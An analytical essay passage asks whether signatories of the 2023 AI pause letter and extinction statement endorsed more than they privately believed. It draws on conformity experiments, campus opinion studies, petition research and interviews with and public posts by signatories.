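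The wine experiment is weaker evidence about how many people endorse what they do not believe. Eleven students went against the group and rated B above A, and people who tasted the wines alone also disagreed about which was better. Some of the 27 probably thought they could taste a difference.

In the second experiment, Willer and colleagues used an essay instead of wine. They gave 76 students a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible, and attributed it to a prize-winning Harvard philosopher. Sixteen students graded it privately, averaging 1.56 on a scale where a C is 2 and a D is 1. The other 60 graded it publicly after four fake readers had praised it, averaging 2.73, about a B minus.

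That gap of more than a full grade reflects both social pressure and learning. The private graders apparently hadn't seen the four favourable opinions, and some of the public graders may have sincerely concluded that they had missed something. The grades students gave one another suggest that both happened. Students who had praised the essay rated the lone critic below the other readers in public, but about the same in private. Those private ratings look more like uncertainty than secret disagreement.

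Such mild pressure also has limits. In a pilot with 18 students, the fake tasters praised the vinegary wine, but the students rated the untainted wine a full point higher. Willer and colleagues tentatively conclude that people need some uncertainty before weak pressure can sway them. Asch got people to agree with plainly wrong answers, but his participants sat in a room with the actors, and an email invitation is more like the computer network. The risk of extinction from AI is clearly uncertain enough to meet Willer's condition, but a researcher can more easily judge for herself whether she supports a six-month pause.

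A third experiment tested whether criticising dissenters makes a person look sincere. Forty-five students read about someone who had publicly praised the Sokal passage, then guessed how he had rated it in an earlier anonymous questionnaire. They guessed an average of 7.73 out of 10 if he had also given a critic of the passage a low score for competence, and 6.31 if he had scored everyone equally. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, object that audiences are often quite alert to people who criticise dissenters in order to look sincere. Either way, criticising colleagues for not signing doesn't show that a signatory believes the statement.

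The participants in all three experiments were students, and in the first two they gave strangers their opinions on things they had probably never considered before. The wine tasters had been told that they would meet for a group discussion afterwards, but they had little reason to expect to deal with one another after that. Willer and colleagues suggest that false enforcement may be stronger in groups whose members depend on one another's approval, and weaker when criticising someone has bad consequences for the critic.

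### Answers that other students might see

Political opinions are a better comparison, because people hold them before a study begins. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri 2024) finds that students at two University of California campuses misreport theirs, and that their public statements are less informative as a result.

He asked students how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, with statements on subjects such as reparations for slavery, Confederate statues and preferred pronouns. He promised a random half that nobody, including the research team, would link their answers to their identity. He told the other half that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and that the laboratory's system already contained their names. He removed the names before showing anyone the answers, but the students had reason to doubt that he would. A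 separate survey had established which answers students considered more socially acceptable on campus.

The first wave took place at Santa Barbara in November 2019, with 320 students. In an early draft of the article, Braghieri (2021) reports that the public group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end than the private group's. He later added two waves, and in the last one, students in the public group saw their full names on the screen. Across all 1,699 students, the effect is about half as large. In his online appendix, it ranges from 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, depending on which statement he leaves out. Answers on less sensitive subjects, such as import tariffs and school uniforms, barely differed between the groups.

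On the original scale, the eight statements common to all three waves shifted by between 0.11 and 0.33 points, with an average of about 0.2. The overshoot this implies depends on how the shift was spread across students. If every student shifted by 0.2 points, hardly anyone switched from rejecting a statement to endorsing it. If only one student in twenty moved, from 3 to 7, then 5% publicly endorsed a statement they privately rejected. If one in ten moved from 4 to 6, the figure is 10%. Provided that few students moved the other way, an overshoot much above 10 percentage points is hard to reconcile with such a small average shift.

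This might still understate the true gap, because students may not have fully trusted the promised anonymity. They also knew that at most a couple of hundred students would see their answers, in a long list, whereas a signature on a famous letter stays online for years, where an employer can find it.

Public statements lost more information than the small average shift suggests. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando's summary for Braghieri's university, reports that they were 30 to 50% less informative than private ones. Braghieri measured informativeness by how much a student's answers revealed about such things as her political affiliation and how much she was willing to give to a related charity.

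His theoretical model offers an explanation. Some people care much more about their image than others do, so they exaggerate by different amounts. A listener who hears an 8 can't tell whether the speaker sincerely means 8 or privately thinks 5. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the listener could subtract that amount and recover the truth. The same problem would affect a list of signatures. Even if someone proved that a tenth of the signatories privately disagreed with the text, readers wouldn't know which ones.

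Listeners often don't correct for social image when they interpret public statements. Braghieri had a separate group of students guess their peers' private opinions, and according to Orlando, the guessers tended to take public statements as authentic unless the researchers drew attention to social image. Newspaper readers who see a list of eminent scientists probably also assume the endorsements are sincere.

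Independent and Republican students, whose views were less welcome on these campuses, shifted more than Democrats. Braghieri tested whether Democrats shifted less because they already agreed with many of the acceptable positions and had no room left to move on the scale. If so, the difference between the two groups should have been greatest on statements where the most Democrats had reached the end of the scale, but it wasn't.

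Because people shade their answers towards what their audience respects, this result doesn't suggest that people in AI generally overstate their concern about extinction. A sceptic at a company whose leaders had all signed the extinction statement would be in roughly the position of a Republican at Santa Barbara. A worried academic whose department laughed at the idea of extinction would have had reason to hide her concern, as David Krueger said scientists did before May 2023. Both may have existed at once, in which case their distortions would partly cancel in the total.

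### Do signatures attract more signatures?

Unlike the wine tasters and the Californian students, participants in online petition experiments have to decide whether to sign a shared text. But these experiments provide much less evidence about what people believe.

van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave people early successes at random on four websites to see whether more success followed. One of the sites was Change.org, which hosts petitions. Quartz's *To jumpstart your favorite cause, help early* describes the sample as 200 new petitions, each with fewer than 15 signatures. The researchers added 12 signatures to a random 100 of them. On this site the result was inconclusive, because the boosted petitions did not attract significantly more signatures afterwards.

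The experiment found no effect, but with 200 petitions on all sorts of subjects, it could easily have missed one. van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore repeated it with 400 petitions of their own, which differed only in controlled ways, and varied the number of added signatures more widely. This time, petitions given more signatures clearly went on to attract more. Helen Margetts and colleagues had already looked for this kind of feedback in 2011, in a purpose-built online environment.

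Small early differences can greatly affect how many signatures a petition collects. *A Field-Experimental Study of Emergent Mobilization in Online Collective Action* (2015) compared similar Change.org petitions that began with similar numbers of signatures and found extreme differences in their final totals. A final total may therefore depend a lot on luck, and a letter with ten times as many signatures as another doesn't necessarily have ten times as much support.

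But people who sign because a list is long may have agreed all along, or the number of names may have persuaded them. Signers who privately disagree are probably rare on a petition website, where a visitor can leave unnoticed. Willer and colleagues mention research in which people became more likely to download an unfamiliar song when they saw that others had downloaded it. Few of those people can have been trying to impress anybody, so people evidently follow others even when joining brings little social reward.

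Suppose 1,000 people sign a letter, and 200 of them would not have signed if the list had been short. If 50 of those 200 would vote against the text in a secret ballot, they add 50 signatures of overshoot. The other 150, who would vote for it, add none. The petition experiments can estimate the 200 but not the 50, because nobody asked the extra signers what they privately thought.

### When success elsewhere silences critics

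Kuran expected revolutions to spread between countries as well as within them, and wrote in 1998 that the fall of one Arab autocracy might encourage hidden dissidents in others to speak up. Shamaileh (2019), in *Never out of Now*, tested a prediction of this kind with survey data from the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and reached Egypt soon after. By chance, the Arab Barometer, a regional opinion survey, had interviewed people in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Lebanon in two rounds, one before or early in the uprisings and one after the Tunisian and Egyptian presidents had fallen.

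In Sudan, the share of respondents who rated the government's performance negatively fell from 39.74% before the uprisings to 14.04% afterwards, and average satisfaction with the government rose from 3.49 to 5.10 on a scale from 0 to 9. In Saudi Arabia the results were mixed, and in Lebanon, where people could already criticise the government fairly freely, support for it didn't change.

Shamaileh explains the Sudanese result with the example of a person who would like gradual reform but prefers the existing government to a revolution, because she remembers the civil war that ended in 2005. As long as a revolution seems impossible, she can safely criticise the government and hope for reform. Once neighbouring governments start falling, her criticism might help cause the chaos she fears, so she keeps quiet, even though her private opinion of the government hasn't changed and no one has threatened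 her.

Shamaileh also looked for signs that people were afraid. He expected frightened people to praise the government but skip questions with no obviously safe answer, such as one about democracy. Saudi respondents became about 36% more likely to skip that question. Sudanese respondents did not, and they skipped fewer questions about the government than before. The share of Sudanese who wanted to emigrate did not fall either, which he takes as a sign that they didn't think life had improved.

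These measures are indirect, and the two rounds had different respondents. In Sudan, Shamaileh's comparison covers only people with less than a secondary education, and the second Lebanese round included only women. Between the Sudanese rounds, the south voted on independence and President Omar al-Bashir promised not to run again, so opinions of the government may really have improved. The 26-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much people misstated their views. But the study shows that a cause can visibly succeed without making people elsewhere more willing to speak up for it.

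Shamaileh's reasoning is especially relevant to instrumental signing. A researcher who wants modest regulation might sign a demand for a six-month pause because she is confident that no pause will happen and hopes the attention will lead to something milder. If governments had started drafting a moratorium, she might have refused to sign. A bandwagon signer would instead become more willing to sign as the campaign made progress.

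### How closely these settings resemble an expert's signature

| Setting | Could people cheaply stay silent? | Who might judge them? | Evidence of private opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asch's lines | No | People in the same room | Answers from people working alone |
| Wine and essay ratings | No | Strangers on a computer network | Anonymous grades |
| Campus opinions | Only by abandoning the survey | Fellow students | Answers from a group promised anonymity |
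| Online petitions | Yes | Hardly anyone | None |
| Arab Barometer interviews | By declining a question | The interviewer, possibly the state | Indirect signs, such as unanswered questions |
| An expert invited to sign in 2023 | Usually | Colleagues, employers, the press | None collected at the moment of signing |

The petition experiments apply well to most of the pause letter's 31,810 signatories, who came to a public web page uninvited and could see that many others had signed. The growing total probably led more people to sign. Few had much to gain from pretending to agree, since an unknown name near the bottom of such a long list brings little credit.

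Invited experts had more reputation at stake, so the campus experiments are a better guide to the pressure they felt. But a signature is all or nothing, unlike an answer on a slider. Someone who would exaggerate her agreement by a fifth of a point will sign against her private opinion only if she was already close to agreeing. She can also say nothing. In Braghieri's first wave, about 12% of students dropped out after he had assigned them to a group, at similar rates in both groups, so the option of leaving made little visible difference. But students who dropped out lost a $5 gift card, and they could easily have shaded their answers instead. For most experts, ignoring an email would have been easier than signing a text they rejected.

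Asch's 32 points are even harder to apply to 2023. His actors were unanimous, while AI researchers could see prominent colleagues on both sides, so a sceptic who declined to sign was not alone. Yann LeCun opposed the pause letter, and Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others attacked it within days.

If the pressure to sign was about as strong as the pressure on the Californian students, then as a rough guess, perhaps a few in every hundred people invited would have signed against their private opinion. The option of staying silent should lower that share, but it could be much higher among employees whose company's head had already signed, if colleagues knew who had been asked. None of these experiments tested experts under pressure to endorse a view about their own field. Experts' opinions may be harder to shift than students', but experts also depend on their colleagues for jobs, grants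 and invitations.

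## What early signatories of the pause letter told interviewers

In the spring of 2023 two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed it. They sent 143 emails, some to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and the rest to early signatories at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. The respondents included a robot ethicist, a philosopher, a doctoral student, an emeritus business school professor and Andrew Barto. Unlike the students in the wine and essay experiments, the respondents had signed a text about their own field or one close to it.

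### What the students asked

Struckman and Kupiec used two questionnaires, one with 20 questions and one with 11. Both contained the same ten statements, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that the letter "reflected my thoughts as an individual". Two others were that a moratorium on AI is necessary and that it will happen. Asking about these separately was sensible, because people can want a pause without expecting one.

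The remaining statements covered topics such as whether the signatories were largely unified, whether AI will do more good than harm, and whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost any task) will arrive within a lifetime. None mentioned extinction. The closest was about whether unintentionally misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is a greater concern than AI that people use maliciously. The forms also had no question about whether colleagues, employers or the other names on the list had influenced anyone, though people could bring this up when explaining why they signed.

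Struckman and Kupiec charted the ratings in an appendix, but they based their written argument mainly on what interviewees told them. They report that almost nobody signed with much hope of a pause, and that a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Yet all the interviewees thought companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast, and that this could be very dangerous. Their public endorsement did not exceed their private belief on that broad claim, but this conclusion does not extend to the letter's specific demand for a pause.

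### Support for a pause

Those who expected the pause to fail were right. In September, Albergotti (2023) noted in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster since the letter. But people can support a demand they expect to fail, as voters for small parties often do. Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to the proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed", though he may well have wanted the moratorium too.

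Alessandro Perilli, who had until recently worked on Red Hat's automation software, is a clearer case of someone endorsing more than he believed. He didn't expect a pause, and he presumably didn't support the letter's central demand for one, since he told Struckman that he didn't want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted rules that would let people examine the data and methods behind new models, without making the models so hard to sell that nobody would try.

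Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He signed it anyway because he thought it could have an impact on the public.

Moshe Vardi, also a computer scientist, said that he "disagreed with almost every line". He can hardly have meant this literally, because some of his own worries resemble the letter's warnings about propaganda and lost jobs. He told Struckman that algorithms were already showing people different realities, that automation had left part of the working class without jobs, and that AI was now ready to take over creative and white-collar tasks. Vardi was also one of three respondents who, with varying degrees of certainty, mentioned regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, which would slow development far more than a six-month pause. So his disagreement with the text doesn't show that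 he was less worried than it implied, and he may have wanted to go further.

Benjamin Rosman agreed with the letter on balance. He called the industry's approach "pretty reckless", feared that scammers and people making toxic substances would misuse the models, and thought the largest models didn't need to be open to the public. He also thought it might still be possible to ban training models above a certain size on some kinds of data, which is close to the letter's demand but narrower.

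Some of this disagreement probably comes from a mismatch between the proposed pause and what worried people. The Future of Life Institute explained in the letter's FAQ that the pause would not apply to systems already on the market. But the interviewees complained a great deal about companies releasing products that nobody understands. Barto said that a civil engineer with a new way of building bridges wouldn't just build one and let the public try it. Alan Winfield, the robot ethicist, asked people to imagine a railway company adopting the motto "move fast and break things". Barto also insisted that regulation should not inhibit research. A rule about releases would have suited people with these views better than a halt to training, but the institute did not offer them a letter calling for such a rule.

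People could want the pause for reasons the letter doesn't give. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he didn't understand why the letter asked for six months until a friend in academic AI explained why he had signed it. The friend, who had long been sceptical that AI would bring doom, began by saying that researchers like himself had all started writing papers about ChatGPT's safety problems. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that someone could sincerely support the pause while rejecting the most frightening argument for it.

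A more permissive text can avoid some of these problems. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about being able to "pace" AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The letter also distinguished between preparing to intervene and intervening immediately. Someone like Perilli might have found such a letter easier to sign honestly, but a signature on it reveals less about how dangerous the signatory thinks AI is.

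### Belief in catastrophe

James Koppel, who trains software engineers and has a doctorate from MIT, feared that AI could wipe out humanity. He thought it was unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to pursue powerful AI. A six-month pause falls well short of that, so he endorsed less than he believed. Any estimate of how much signatories overstated their beliefs overall has to weigh people like him against people like Perilli.

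Most of the others talked about more immediate problems. Many brought up job losses, and several feared misinformation, people becoming attached to chatbots, or a few companies gaining more power than governments. All respondents were also hopeful about some part of the field, such as drug discovery or the scientific study of intelligence.

Struckman and Kupiec describe the interviewees' views on extinction more strongly in one place than in another. They write that the existential risks in the letter are "not definitively shared" by the people they spoke with. In a shorter summary of the study, they write that many were not primarily concerned about such risks. Both statements are weaker than saying the interviewees thought extinction wouldn't happen. Vardi said "doomsday is not upon us", but added that he wasn't saying whether it was coming. He wanted people to deal with the present danger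 first.

In an August 2023 WIRED article about the study, quoted by MIT News, Will Knight wrote that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". The word "looming" keeps this fairly close to Vardi's position. But Knight wrote about whether people were worried, while Struckman and Kupiec summarized what worried them most. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could easily spend an interview on job losses, because people are already losing jobs. Readers could also think Knight meant everyone who signed the letter, but the study heard from 37 people.

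Barto's case shows the risk of inferring disbelief from what someone emphasises. On 27 April he talked to Struckman about careless engineering and propagandists using AI. He also warned that a system will optimise whatever objective its designers give it, in ways they can't foresee, which is a standard starting point for arguments that AI could escape human control. About a month later, he signed the extinction statement. Someone sorting the interviewees into those worried about the present and those worried about extinction could easily have put him in the wrong group.

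The pause letter never asserts that extinction is likely, so even interviewees who dismissed extinction may have believed what they signed. If newspaper readers concluded that thousands of experts expected doomsday, they believed something stronger than the signatories had endorsed. The interviews are good evidence that this conclusion was wrong, but weaker evidence that people misrepresented their own view of the danger by signing.

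### Developers, regulators and the public

The interviewees' reasons for signing fell into three groups, according to whom they hoped to influence. Some wanted to help AI developers who would have liked to be more careful. Many of these interviewees worked in technology, and they blamed the race on competition rather than on the people in it. Struckman and Kupiec call this competition "Moloch", after a figure in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Companies may not want to race, but any company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. A public call to slow down could give a cautious company some justification for doing so. The less optimistic interviewees thought companies were too ambitious to use it.

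This hope depends more than the other two on the letter's demand, because a company can point to a thousand experts asking for a pause only if they really did ask for one. The institute reasoned similarly in its FAQ, writing that the labs would probably like to pause but feel unable to, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. A signatory who privately opposed any pause would be offering companies an excuse for something he didn't want them to do. Perilli's position therefore makes good sense as an attempt to get regulation but little as an attempt to help developers stop.

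Regulators were the second audience. Interviewees thought that governments usually respond slowly to new technologies, and hoped the letter would make them act faster. None of them thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market, and it mattered to Vardi that many technology leaders, including some from industry, said so publicly. Winfield argued that regulation had made aviation both innovative and safe. The letter could serve this aim even if the pause never happened or was a bad idea. An extreme demand can make a moderate one look reasonable, and the institute wrote that the proposed pause could "help channel the political will" for its other policies.

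The third audience was the public. Koppel said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously. Others wanted to correct misunderstandings. Chuck Anderson, a computer science professor at Colorado State University, had worried for years that the popular press and poorly reviewed publications were misleading people about what AI could do. According to Struckman and Kupiec, many interviewees disliked how public discussion swung between visions of utopia and annihilation.

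The letter was an odd way to make public debate more accurate, because readers couldn't tell which of its fears a given signatory shared. An academic who signed for that purpose but rejected the most dramatic passages still lent them her authority. The letter did bring AI risk more attention, but she had also wanted a more accurate debate.

### Signing before anyone could see a crowd

The bandwagon reading is an alternative to these motives. Its simplest version fails for people whom the institute approached weeks before publication, because there was no public crowd to follow. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter* (Kahn, 2023) reported how many people had signed on 29 March, too late to influence a researcher who had agreed in the middle of the month.

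She could still expect a crowd, and in Kuran's model expectations are enough. But the model makes a demanding prediction about people like Baeza-Yates and Vardi. In the worked example with social rewards at twice the value of integrity (b = 2c), someone with a private preference of 0.1, who rejects most of what a text says, endorses it only if

0.1 > 1/2 + (1 − 2Sₑ)

which means that she must expect more than 70% of people to endorse it. Nobody had reason to expect seven in ten AI researchers to sign a call for a moratorium. People with such strong objections should have been among the last to join, after a long list had made refusal uncomfortable, and instead some of them were near the top.

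Some academics may have signed partly because they liked the idea of appearing next to Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the letter. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, later made a related accusation. He told Axios, in *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), that the letter's authors were "virtue signaling" and claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. But Hoffman was talking about the letter's authors, not its other signatories, and his own company was building AI models. The reasons for signing that Struckman and Kupiec report all concern effects on other people's behaviour.

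Kuran's model leaves out such reasons, but they are easy to add. Let W be how much a person values the outcome she hopes for, such as new regulation, and let Δ be how much she thinks her signature raises its probability. She then signs a text she partly rejects if

reputational gain + ΔW > cost to her integrity

Suppose a potential signatory values new regulation at 1,000 points, loses 5 points of integrity by signing, and gains no reputation from it. If she is a well-known professor and thinks her name raises the chance of regulation by one percentage point, the expected benefit is 10 points, so she signs. If she would be the 30,000th person on the list and thinks her name raises the chance by one in a million, the expected benefit is 0.001 points. She then signs only if she agrees with the text closely enough to lose almost no integrity by signing.

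If people signed the letter mainly for the effect it would have, the gap between what they endorsed and what they believed should be largest among famous and early signatories, whereas if social pressure grew as more people signed, the gap should be largest among late ones. The interviews fit the first pattern but can't confirm it, because Struckman and Kupiec deliberately wrote to early signatories and had no late ones to compare them with. The evidence would have been much stronger if they had sent the same questionnaire to a hundred people who signed in mid-April and those people had agreed with the letter more closely than Vardi did.

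An instrumental signer may also care a great deal about who else is on the list. Baeza-Yates said that the letter could have an impact "given the main signatories". He must have known or guessed some of the names when he decided, and they made him more willing to sign. He valued the names because they would attract attention, and he gave no sign of worrying about what those people would think of him if he refused, although from the outside his choice looks like following the crowd. Even an experiment that randomly hid the famous names from some invitees might wrongly classify him as giving in to social pressure, since he might not have signed without those names even if he felt no such pressure. The experimenter would also have to vary whether anyone would find out that an invitee had declined.

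The timing argument has some gaps. Both campaigns put eminent names at the top of their lists, so being among the first hundred doesn't prove that someone signed early. Some early MIT signatories, such as the doctoral student Samuel Tenka, may have heard about the letter from colleagues or the news rather than from the Future of Life Institute. The two student interviewers also didn't ask signatories whether they had followed a crowd, and people unwilling to admit this were unlikely to volunteer it.

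### Answers given after weeks of criticism

Most of the dated conversations were held between 21 April and 8 May, roughly three to six weeks after the letter became public. The reference list dates one to 23 March, before the press had covered the letter, but this is probably an error because the questions covered the letter's public reception.

By late April, critics had attacked the letter on several grounds. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that believers in longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, had promoted artificial general intelligence as a saviour and helped create the problem they now feared. According to Axios, other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what existing models could do. Academics who wanted to keep these critics' respect had good reason to say they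 had signed because of misinformation and unsafe engineering. The interviews may therefore understate how many signatories feared extinction when they signed.

Distancing doesn't easily explain why Koppel defended a position more extreme than the letter's, or why interviewees insisted that AI development was too fast. It was also unflattering for Baeza-Yates to admit that he had signed a request he thought was wrong, when he could have called the letter imperfect but broadly right. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ, published on 31 March, two days after the first wide coverage, already answered a question about signatories who had "hedged their responses". Some signatories evidently had reservations before there had been weeks of criticism.

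Struckman and Kupiec let every interviewee read and approve how the paper represented them. This makes misquotation unlikely and means that Vardi stood by his remark about almost every line. It also let people remove anything embarrassing, such as an admission that they had signed because a famous colleague had asked. Some contributors stayed anonymous in print, but the students had contacted them by email and knew who many of them were, which may have made them less candid.

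The course paper was not peer reviewed. Its authors were open about their sympathies and ended by appealing to computer scientists to slow down and consider the context of their work. Those sympathies may have led them to stress what the interviewees had in common. They also wanted to hear from experts with small public platforms, who are the most likely to feel that the press had misunderstood their signatures and to welcome a chance to explain, whereas signatories who agreed with every word had less to clarify.

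Only about a quarter of the emails led to a contribution, so the views of the people who didn't reply could greatly change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 37 contributors doubted the apocalyptic scenario. The share of doubters among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from 21%, if all those who didn't reply believed in the scenario, to 95%, if they all doubted it. These numbers are rough, because at least one interviewee, the former Microsoft vice-president Yu-Ting Kuo, hadn't signed the letter. We can't tell from the study what share of even the early signatories endorsed more than they believed. But a few cases are enough to prove that some did, and Perilli and Baeza-Yates are hard to explain any other way.

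## How signatories qualified their support in public

The MIT interviewees explained themselves weeks after signing, to students who had written to ask. Other signatories published explanations unprompted, several within about a week of the text's release. Kuran trusted documents from before a revolution more than later memories of it. These posts come fairly close to that standard, although the signatories had already signed when they wrote them and knew that critics might read them.

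### Reasons for signing the pause letter

Robert O'Callahan, a software developer at Google who stressed that he was speaking for himself, gave one of the plainest explanations for signing in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, published on 3 April (O'Callahan, 2023). He agreed with what the letter says and thought its measures very likely to do good. He then listed reasons that had not moved him to sign. He wasn't a fan of the Future of Life Institute, Elon Musk or any other signatory. He didn't think a pause would solve every problem, and he wasn't confident that it would happen. He also didn't want to hype language models, help one company against another, or give academics time to publish papers, a motive he had seen Scott Aaronson discuss and thought was beneath him.

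O'Callahan qualified his motives for signing the letter and his expectations of it, but he disowned none of its clauses. He wrote that he would be "delighted" to get the pause but didn't expect to. He also defended the pause against the two objections he thought strongest, which someone who wanted only the headlines would have had little reason to do. The first was that China would overtake the West. He considered this very unlikely because Western-aligned countries had a lead in training large models, control over the best chips and most of the best researchers. The second was that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, making the next large model a bigger and more dangerous jump. He doubted that this would outweigh the benefits of pausing.

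The Guardian (2023) reported in September that even Max Tegmark, the letter's organiser, said he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards more powerful models.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, expressed no reservations. In a 29 March comment on a forum copy of the letter, *FLI open letter* (2023), he wrote that he had signed and strongly supported it. He argued that Americans, 4% of the world's population, were imposing a risk of extinction on the other 96% without their consent.

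Stuart Russell, who had advised the institute on the letter, complained in a World Economic Forum video, *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, that some people thought it would ban AI research. He described it as a call for a pause on "the development and release of still more powerful models" so that regulation could catch up. He was right about research, since the letter explicitly rules out a pause on AI development in general. But its demand covers only training, so a company that had finished training a stronger model before the pause could have released it without breaking the letter's terms. Russell's summary was slightly stricter than the text because it also covered release, so his signature doesn't exaggerate his support.

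Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, wrote on the day the letter became public that he had not helped draft it and that there were "things to fuss over". One example was the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's architecture or training data, so he asked how anyone could tell whether another system was more powerful. He signed because he supported the letter's spirit, which he took to be caution until people understood the risks and benefits better.

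Shortly afterwards, in *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus called the letter imperfect and accepted that people had legitimate concerns about its hype. He still thought that language models were unreliable and not close to artificial general intelligence. This is in some tension with the letter's claim that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", though he did not single out that sentence. He thought even unreliable models could do great damage, because companies were deploying them so quickly and with so little regulation. Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) reported that he signed because of misinformation, which he feared would turn the 2024 American election into a "train wreck".

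Marcus believed he was typical in this. He wrote that many signatories worried at least as much about short-term risks as about long-term ones, and later, in *I am not afraid of robots*, that many of the more than 50,000 signatories had nothing to do with long-term risk. He had no survey to support this, but it matches what Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees told them. His own position was consistent, since he wanted the pause and had been calling language models untrustworthy since before the letter.

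Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, wrote on Twitter that he didn't agree with everything in the letter, Semafor reported. He said he signed because the speed of the race was "not safe for something the creators consider as potentially an existential risk". He added that it was time to "take a breath, coordinate and carry on".

It isn't clear from the quoted words which parts Mostaque rejected, but he did support a temporary halt. His argument for one didn't require him to believe in the existential risk himself, because racing to build a system is reckless if its builders think it might be that dangerous, whether or not they are right. But he probably took the risk seriously too, since the Center for AI Safety lists him among the signatories of the extinction statement released two months later.

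### Schneier and the word "extinction"

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, is the best-documented case of a signatory whose beliefs didn't match the text he signed. He signed the extinction statement and was surprised by the headlines that followed. On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement's release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction."

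He said he had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a danger worth taking seriously without panic. He had thought society could surely spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have concentrated on the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Two statements Schneier made before signing are evidence that he didn't invent this explanation after an embarrassing headline. He quoted a talk he had given in April at the RSA Conference, a computer security event, in which he listed AI alongside synthetic biology and nuclear weapons as technologies that could have catastrophic consequences. He also quoted his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, where he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" because simpler technologies already posed most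 of its security risks. Both passages fit his account that he believed in an equal effort against AI risk but not in the premise about extinction, though he had endorsed both by signing.

His case doesn't fit any of the five readings of a signature, because he read the text carelessly and misunderstood it. He didn't follow a crowd, knowingly sign something false for effect, or weigh up the text and accept it on balance. A secret ballot can correct for social pressure, but one held on 29 May would probably have missed his mistake, because he would have misread the same sentence in private and voted yes. He would therefore have added nothing to overshoot, even though his signature gave the public a false impression of what he believed.

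It is unknown how many other signatories made Schneier's mistake. Making it required an unusual combination of views, since most people who think AI belongs with nuclear war would also accept some small chance of extinction. A commenter on the forum page *Statement on AI Extinction* described Schneier's post as "something like a retraction" and then defended the statement's brevity, arguing that saying little was essential for getting such an impressive list of names. That is probably true, but some people will sign such a short statement after only a few seconds' thought.

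Other critics claimed that signatories believed less than the public thought. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. They concluded that more urgent harms, such as growing inequality, deserved more weight. Schneier quoted this and agreed. The claim is a guess about the other 350 or so signatories, who could have accepted it without contradicting themselves because the statement gives no date. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had a better argument, that a global "priority" should be urgent as well as important. Readers who share that understanding of the word will take the signatories to mean that the danger is near.

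Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, had signed the pause letter, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). So at least one prominent supporter of a pause publicly argued against making extinction the focus.

Low estimates of the risk are easier to reconcile with the statement than Schneier's denial of the risk. A commenter on another copy of *Statement on AI Extinction* says that Scott Aaronson, who signed, had just put the probability of doom at 2%. The claim is second-hand, but even if accurate, it doesn't suggest that he overstated his view, because a 2% chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths.

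### Whether one may sign a text one partly rejects

Most of these signatories put their names to a statement they wouldn't have written themselves. People argued from the first day about whether that was honest, particularly on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about advanced AI discuss it.

One forum member argued against signing it in the discussion of *FLI open letter*. The letter calls for companies and outside experts to develop shared protocols during the pause that make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". He didn't believe anyone could produce such protocols. If the letter succeeded and the companies announced that they had produced them, he wrote, he would want to be able to object. But they could fairly ask why he had signed a letter saying this was possible within six months, and they would have reason not to trust his public statements again.

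Another member pointed out that the letter calls for a pause of *at least* six months, so someone who thinks the protocols will take decades can read it as support for an indefinite pause. The first member admitted he had missed this. His example is also weak because the passage about protocols sets a standard without promising that anyone can meet it. A signatory could reject the companies' protocols because they fell short of that standard.

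After a night's sleep he still refused to sign, now because of passages about government. He disliked the implication that the problem with technology leaders is that they are unelected, and he feared that a government moratorium would be clumsy or corrupt. He would have signed a narrower letter that argued only for the pause.

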